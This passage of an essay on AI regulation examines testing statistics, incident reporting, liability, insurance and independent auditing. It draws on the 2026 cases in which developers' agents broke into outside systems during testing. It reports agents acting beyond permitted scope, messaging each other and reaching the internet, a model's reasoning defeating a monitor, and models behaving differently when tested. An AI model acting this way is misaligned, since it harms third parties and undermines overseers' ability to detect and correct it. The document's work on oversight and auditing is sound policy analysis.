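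A rule about cheating therefore wouldn't automatically favour the developer with the biggest model. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both rich, did best on Gray Swan's test. If that's because they spent more on safety training, the rule would rightly favour them. A regulator could check by publishing each safety test's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

### How many clean tests are enough

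Suppose a model passes every trial. How confident should a regulator be that it is safe? If the model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes every one of a set of independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 470,000 trials if one fails.

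Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an example of how low such rates can be. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, a rate of about 4 in 100,000. An outside evaluator running 1,000 tests from the same mix would have had a 96 percent chance of seeing no break-ins.

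Even 141,006 runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. Four of the six break-ins came from the same exercise and hit the same organisation, so they were hardly independent. Clean runs can be repetitive too, and a thousand runs of an easy exercise provide almost no evidence about a hard one.

### Incidents per unit of use

Real use provides far more trials than any evaluator could run, including situations that no evaluator would invent. A regulator could therefore count each model's incidents and divide by how much people use it. If Alder has 100 incidents in a billion conversations and Birch has 10 in 10 million, Birch has fewer incidents but ten times the rate.

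Conversations are a poor unit, though, because helping with homework carries much less risk than running a hospital's computers for a day. Unless regulators calculate separate rates for different uses, a company could look safe just by selling mostly to schools.

The conditions and the definition of an incident matter at least as much. Stokel-Walker reports that the AI Security Institute found models acting outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs, or about 8 percent. This rate is almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review, but the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. It also counted any action outside the scope, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations.

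The institute's overall rate would also mislead a buyer, because the models differed so much. Of the 19 forbidden actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none came from the other five models tested.

### How counting reports can punish openness

Regulators usually count the incidents that companies report, which may be very different from the incidents that occur. Suppose two firms have the same amount of use:

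| Firm | Actual incidents | Reported incidents | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| B | 60 | 6 | 10% |

Firm B is three times as dangerous as Firm A but looks three times as safe. If customers choose the firm with fewer reports, Firm A loses business for being honest. Dividing reports by use doesn't help, because the error is in the number of incidents reported. This could happen without Firm B lying, if it hardly looked for incidents.

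Public incident lists already have this bias. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' wishes. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other companies' agents never do. METR warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

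Warning about a risk can count against a company. When OpenAI said in December 2025 that its next models might pose serious cybersecurity risks, the OECD recorded the announcement as a hazard in *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). A company that kept quiet about the same risk would have had a cleaner record.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, four large developers disclosed that their models had entered or used outsiders' systems without permission during training or testing. The next table lists the main cases, who found them, and how long discovery and disclosure took.

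| Developer and case | Who found it | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI's monitoring then traced it to OpenAI's models | About 9 days | 2 days |
| OpenAI: a dormant wiki, from May | A wiki moderator noticed the posts; outside researchers published the story | Up to 4 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| OpenAI: an Australian Medicare site, June | OpenAI, in a later review | About 2 months | About 4 weeks, to the government |
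| Anthropic: three cases, from April | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 months | 6 days |
| Anthropic: a fourth case, January | Anthropic, in a second search | About 7 months | Several weeks |
| Meta: one case, date not given | Probably Irregular, an outside tester | Not known | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Google: three cases, May | Irregular, which alerted developers in late July | About 2 months | About 7 weeks |

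Some of these times are estimates. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visits from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the wiki figure in the table is based on the assumption that the company's staff knew by then. OpenAI acknowledged the case on 5 September, a day after the researchers published their report. It said it had treated such behaviour as a research question, not a security matter. The Medicare dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which drew on newspaper reports and OpenAI's account.

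In most cases, discovering the incident took longer than disclosing it. A reporting deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the seven months that passed before Anthropic found its fourth case. Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to notice either. It reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the break-in.

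OpenAI had an earlier chance to act. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. A company can have the evidence it needs and still fail to act on it, as Target did with its alarms.

One disclosure evidently led to others. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found the problem and, on 27 July, told Irregular, which ran the exercises. Irregular told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Meta disclosed its case on 6 August (ABC News, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google confirmed its own cases only on 18 September, and the *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report them.

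Google's delay of about seven weeks looks bad next to Meta's, although Google said it had contacted the affected organisations. OpenAI's record is mixed, and its fastest disclosure came after the victim had announced the breach. Anthropic was the quickest to publish what it had found itself, but its first search missed the fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

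The raw count would make OpenAI look by far the worst. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by mid-October. OpenAI took months to find or publish most of these cases, which went back to the late spring and early summer. The page includes cases that affected no outsider's system, which another developer might never publish. A regulator couldn't fairly rank the four companies without knowing how hard each one searched and what it chose to count, and any developer that never searched its records would rank best with a count of zero.

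### Making incident reports comparable

In September, OpenAI adopted its own disclosure rules, promising to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases involving third parties can take longer. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. These rules are an improvement, but most of the serious cases in the table involved third parties and so would probably have been on the slower track. OpenAI also still decides which track applies.

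Reports from outsiders, such as users, researchers and affected companies, would give regulators something to check a company's figures against. They can even help estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose outsiders independently find ten incidents at Firm A, nine of which it had already reported, and ten at Firm B, only one of which it had reported. Biologists use the same kind of data to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

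total ≈ (reported by the firm × found by outsiders) / found by both

This gives 18 × 10 / 9 = 20 incidents for Firm A and 6 × 10 / 1 = 60 for Firm B, which are the true figures. Real estimates would be rougher, especially for Firm B, where one more match would halve the estimate. They would also tend to be too low, because the incidents outsiders notice are often the ones a firm feels it has to report. And outsiders probably watch famous firms more closely.

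Penalties for concealment can make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. Suppose reporting costs a firm $1 million in lost business, and an unreported incident has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. If the firm would then lose the same business and pay a fine, reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $9 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. With a fine of that size, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50 percent for reporting to be cheaper.

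Regulators should fine firms for hiding incidents rather than for having them, since a fine for having them would give firms more reason to hide them. But a fine for hiding known incidents also gives firms a reason not to look. Regulators could therefore require firms to keep records of what their agents do, search those records regularly, and report how much they searched. "Six incidents in 141,006 runs" is much more useful than "six incidents" because it gives a rate. With figures on use, regulators could calculate the same rate for models on the market.

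Regulators could also make honest reporting less damaging to firms by keeping early reports confidential. European incident reports go to officials, not the public, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Hospitals then can't use the reports to choose a supplier, so officials would have to publish comparable rates later. TNW also says the wiki case doesn't fit neatly into any European reporting category because it caused no measurable harm. A law that covers only serious harm will miss such cases, which are useful warnings.

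### Making developers pay for harm

With legal liability, officials wouldn't have to measure safety in advance. If a model causes harm, the victims sue and the developer pays. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm by whatever method works best, including methods no regulator has thought of. Lawsuits can also uncover concealed facts, because courts can order a company to hand over its records.

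The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations that decide which works better:

- **Knowledge.** Companies often know more than officials about their own risks and how to reduce them, which favours liability.
- **Ability to pay.** A company can't pay more than it owns, which favours regulation when the harm could be enormous.
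- **Escape from lawsuits.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may not sue, which also favours regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have to act only when harm occurs, while regulators have to supervise everyone, which favours liability.

For everyday faults, these considerations mostly favour liability. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice knows whom to blame, and the developer can afford to compensate it. For catastrophic harm, they favour regulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million because it can lose no more than it is worth. It would refuse to spend $100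 million a year to remove the danger, even though this would prevent five times as much expected harm.

The incidents of 2026 show how those responsible for a breach can escape being sued, because an organisation can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about. According to Bot Mutiny, Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, 84 days after it happened. When victims or officials do know, legal action can follow quickly. TNW reports that 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face case.

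Liability deters a start-up less than a rich rival, because a start-up with $10 million can lose no more than that, however much damage its model does. Unlike compliance costs, this would favour small developers, including reckless ones. But large companies can afford better lawyers and longer lawsuits, so the overall effect could go either way.

The type of liability matters for a company with a strong safety reputation. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to examine its precautions. Alder could then present its clean audit, and the lawsuit would partly become another test of paperwork. Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was, so Alder and Birch would pay the same for the same accident. But a careful developer would sometimes pay for accidents it could not reasonably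 have prevented, and courts would still have to decide how much of the harm was caused by the model and how much by the user.

### What insurers charge

Insurers charge companies today for the risk of future lawsuits. If an insurer charged Alder $3 million for $100 million of cover and Birch $1 million for the same cover, a hospital chain would learn that the insurer considered Alder the greater risk, even if the two companies held identical certificates. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, which is the incentive AIUC's founders cite.

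That incentive should make prices fairly accurate for common accidents, but rare ones are much harder to price. Suppose insurers have covered similar AI companies for 100 company-years without a major claim. By the 3/n rule, the chance of a major claim could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3 percent a year, so the expected annual cost of $100 million of cover could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $3 million. Two honest insurers could quote very different prices from the same evidence, and neither price would be strong evidence of the company's safety.

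Insurers also normally cap what they will pay and can exclude some kinds of harm. If a policy covers $100 million, its price doesn't depend on whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $500 billion. Insurers prefer to spread their losses over many unrelated accidents, but one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. To limit that risk, an insurer might refuse cover or charge every AI company a high price. Either response would reflect the insurer's own finances more than any developer's safety.

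Companies with long records and plenty of data to show the insurer would benefit most. A newcomer would pay higher premiums because it has no record, much as a new drug company waits longer for approval. The largest developers could avoid the insurer's test by covering their own losses, unless the law required them to buy insurance. An insurer with little data might also rely on a developer's reputation and give Alder a discount for its brand.

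Insurance prices would be most useful if every developer had to buy the same minimum cover and publish what it paid. Otherwise, a low price might only mean that the policy excluded the worst dangers.

### Why catastrophic risk still needs some process rules

None of these measures can directly show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Even if ten developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be 3 percent per company per year, as in the insurance example. Few people would accept a risk that high. The ten-year record would be even weaker evidence because the models in the tenth year would be very different from those in the first.

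A regulator can learn more by testing each barrier to a disaster separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: a safeguard lets a dangerous request through, a monitor misses it, and staff don't stop the user in time. If evaluators test each barrier 300 times without a failure, each probably fails less than about 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three would fail together less than about once in a million attempts. Showing this takes 900 trials, while testing the whole chain directly would take about 3 million.

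It is dangerous to assume that barriers fail independently, as it was to assume this of mortgages bundled into securities. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated, so the same mistake defeated both barriers. If the monitor in the example failed whenever the safeguard did, the chance of all three barriers failing would be about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. Evaluators therefore need to test some barriers together and look for causes that could disable several at once.

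Near misses provide less direct evidence. None of the incidents of 2026 was a catastrophe, but they showed that models could leave test environments that their developers thought were sealed. Officials can learn from such cases only if someone kept the records, so they still need process rules that require record-keeping. In August, Anthropic could find a break-in from January because it still had the transcript. METR says that none of the agents in its 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

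A process rule is easiest to defend when the harm is too rare to count, the precaution is clearly connected to the harm, and an inspector can check that the precaution works. A duty to keep and search agents' records meets all three conditions. So does a duty to isolate dangerous tests from the internet. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if its test computers had been properly cut off, and an inspector could check the isolation of Alder's test computers by trying to open a web page on one. A duty to publish a statement of safety principles, which Alder could write in an afternoon, meets only the first condition.

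## How can tests be kept independent of the firms tested?

In the official emissions test, a laboratory runs a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and measures its exhaust. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from clues such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. The American versions passed, and Volkswagen advertised them as "clean diesel". Although the test was outcome-based, it gave Volkswagen a reputation its cars didn't deserve.

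The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on public roads, using portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official test. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the result. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. In September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models, it admitted to using software to cheat the official test.

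The European Union added a road test for new car models in September 2017. The route and traffic vary, so the test has no fixed pattern for a car's software to recognise. The rule at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and was tightened to 1.43 times in 2020. Since September 2020, the European Commission has also been able to run its own tests on approved cars already on sale, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

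AI models, too, may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the difficulty of protecting safety evaluations from deception the "Volkswagen problem". Anyone can buy access to a released model, much as the engineers could get a Jetta, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test these, and a developer that can choose its evaluator may choose one that asks for little.

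### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

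Plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

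1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

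Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system to take the readings again, and found that many of the auditors' reports were false. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles, an air pollutant, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

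| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Repeat checks | None until the surprise visits | 20 percent of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the result can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for it. Some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

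About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary) was about 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the entire legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

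Honest auditing reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on the reports. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, but many remained above the limit, so the share of readings within it barely rose. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

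Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. When the bonuses were added later, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but this evidence isn't experimental.

The parts of this system probably depend on one another. An auditor who earns a higher fee but faces no checks can still invent readings. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts business, even when someone occasionally repeats the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the system could easily get much weaker results.

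Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the people who repeat the readings start colluding with the auditors.

### Letting the industry run the tests

AI companies could instead run a joint body that writes the rules and checks its members. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA, which inspects them, fines them and can bar them from the business permanently. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and can overrule it.

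Thomas, a law student at Harvard, argues that AI companies cut back on safety because their competitors do, and that antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on common standards. Requiring them all to join a body paid for by the industry would bind them to the same standards. The body could also hire experts at market salaries and update its tests quickly. FINRA's minor rule changes, for example, take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would give similar powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that includes every major frontier developer except xAI. Each company would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would supervise the Forum.

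The chemical industry tried a much weaker version. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The programme did not require outsiders to check the assessments, and when researchers studied it, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

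King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using government records on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were. They then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

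so that a large plant wouldn't look bad just for being large. Finally, they averaged the results for each company's plants and measured how they changed from year to year.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier than expected for their size and type of product. After the programme began, the industry as a whole improved faster than before, but members improved more slowly than non-members and no faster than they had previously. As with the TRUSTe seal, a customer who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been wrong on average.

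The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that the programme didn't help them. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox found no benefit from membership in either version of the analysis.

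Thomas's proposal has the penalties and government supervision that Responsible Care lacked, so the chemical industry's experience doesn't refute it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body backed by a powerful government regulator, which a close observer considered highly successful. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

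An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so a newcomer's competitors would help govern the organisation that judged it. Thomas replies that compliance costs hardly matter when a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that newcomers could object to unfair rules during public consultations. Thomas's reply deals with the expense, but existing members could still write tests that suited their current practices. Thomas also suggests that the body might set process requirements because they are easier to verify. Alder would do well on those requirements. It would be safer to let companies' engineers help design the tests but have someone else choose the evaluators and decide who passes.

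### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out how such audits could work. Several of them belong to organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would probably get more work if governments required audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, and employees of leading AI developers. These ties are the kind of interest that AVERI wants auditors to disclose, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

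Brundage and colleagues want to ban fees that depend on an audit's findings, but they don't think a ban is enough. An auditor may still fear losing the next contract, or access to the next model, if its report is harsh. Paying in advance, as borrowers could pay rating agencies, wouldn't remove that fear. They suggest that the money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They consider the evidence too limited to recommend any one of these, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

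The Gujarat experiment supports combining a central fund with random assignment. Suppose six developers each pay $1 million a year into a fund, and a regulator draws lots to decide which evaluator tests which developer. A developer then couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, and the evaluator would get the same fee whatever it found.

Paying evaluators from a fund would also prevent any single developer from taking away a large share of their income. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's revenue. An evaluator that tested only those six developers, for equal fees, would get almost 17 percent of its revenue from each.

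Assigning auditors by lot would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. The experiment there had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while an AI evaluator would deal with the same few companies repeatedly, and its staff might hope to work for them. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in a company they audit. Other specialists on the team could own shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts.

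Assigning auditors at random could also send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills. Under AVERI's proposal, a lead auditor could hire specialists for the parts it couldn't do itself. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer probably would.

Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factories, because a second evaluator can run the same tasks on the same version of a model. If the first evaluator falsified ten results and the second repeated a random fifth of the tests, the chance of repeating at least one of the ten would be about 89 percent. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty. The second evaluator would have to run each task many times and compare failure rates.

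### What evaluators may see

An honest evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
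| 2 | Several months | Some of the model's internal workings, safety records, and staff in several departments | Systems the company hides; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Records protected against tampering; surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

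In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They didn't think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet. Even level 2 would cost the smallest company subject to the main duties of the American state laws only about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, so the cost is unlikely to entrench anyone.

Volkswagen would probably have passed a level 1 audit, in which the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At level 2, auditors would check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent developers from watching tests or training models on the questions. They want audits to cover the whole company, because a developer could otherwise offer its best-behaved model for testing while selling or using a more dangerous one. That risk is greater when cheating rates vary widely among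 a company's models, as they do among Google's.

Evaluators usually get much less access than this. Brundage and colleagues report that most could only send a model questions and read its answers, often with days or a few weeks to finish. Some developers limited questions so tightly that testing was difficult, or changed the model partway through. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But free access is of limited use if evaluators can't see the records that explain what the model did.

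### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let outside researchers examine how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR, and the third was on contract to METR from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on events between 7 and 13 July.

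OpenAI could redact Wijk and colleagues' report before publication. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Other evaluators should include a similar statement so that readers know whether the company's cuts changed the message. However, evaluators can vouch only for the material they saw.

The unanswered questions listed in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) mostly concern what the investigators didn't see. According to Fortune, OpenAI limited the investigation to the attack itself, leaving out the agents' earlier activity and what happened after it discovered the attack. It also didn't give the investigators access to the internal model that was largely responsible. The six-day investigation was shorter than even a level 1 audit would normally be, although it covered one incident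 rather than a whole system.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation after imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that legislators might have to require it after serious incidents.

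The complaint is fair, since a company can improve its reputation for safety by advertising an investigation whose limits few customers will read about. But a developer that refused to let investigators in would have avoided the complaint. A law that required every developer to give investigators the same minimum access after a serious incident would stop companies from gaining by refusing it.

Regulation would also have to settle who may publish test results. If a developer can block publication and five of ten evaluations go badly, the public may see only the five good ones. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and have their objections recorded, but leave the conclusions to the auditor. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The FRONTIER Act would send reports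 to officials and the developer at the same time, which would also help keep the auditor's conclusions independent.

### When strict licences protect evaluators

Strict rules for evaluators could entrench a few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If a licence required a long record, a large staff and no recent ties to the industry, perhaps three organisations would qualify, and they could become as secure as the big credit rating agencies. Anthropic's draft bill has lax registration rules, under which almost anyone could qualify and developers could choose the most lenient evaluators.

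Random assignment makes this choice easier, because adding evaluators doesn't help developers find a lenient one if they can't choose who tests them. A new evaluator could also get work without first becoming well known. In the Gujarat experiment, every certified auditor of the relevant type could volunteer. But Duflo and colleagues assigned plants to each audit firm in proportion to its number of teams, so a regulator that copied this rule would still give most of the work to the largest evaluators. The regulator could reserve some tests for new evaluators.

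A regulator could also judge evaluators by results. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have engineers plant known faults in test models and count how many each evaluator finds. Suppose there are 20 faults and an evaluator must find 14 to get a licence. If the chance of finding each fault is independent of the others, an evaluator with an 80 percent chance per fault would pass about 91 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent chance would pass about 6 percent of the time. A new organisation with three excellent testers could then beat a famous one. The planted faults would have to change regularly, and the test couldn't measure how well an evaluator finds dangers that nobody has thought of.

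Accreditation by specialty would help small evaluators too. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with endorsements for specialties, so that a small team of biologists could qualify to test for weapons risks even if it couldn't audit a whole company. They also want an overseer that can withdraw accreditation, like the board that supervises American financial auditors. The threat of withdrawal is credible only if there are enough other evaluators to take over the work. If three shared the work equally and the overseer removed one, each of the others would have to do 50 percent more, and the overseer might tolerate a bad evaluator instead.
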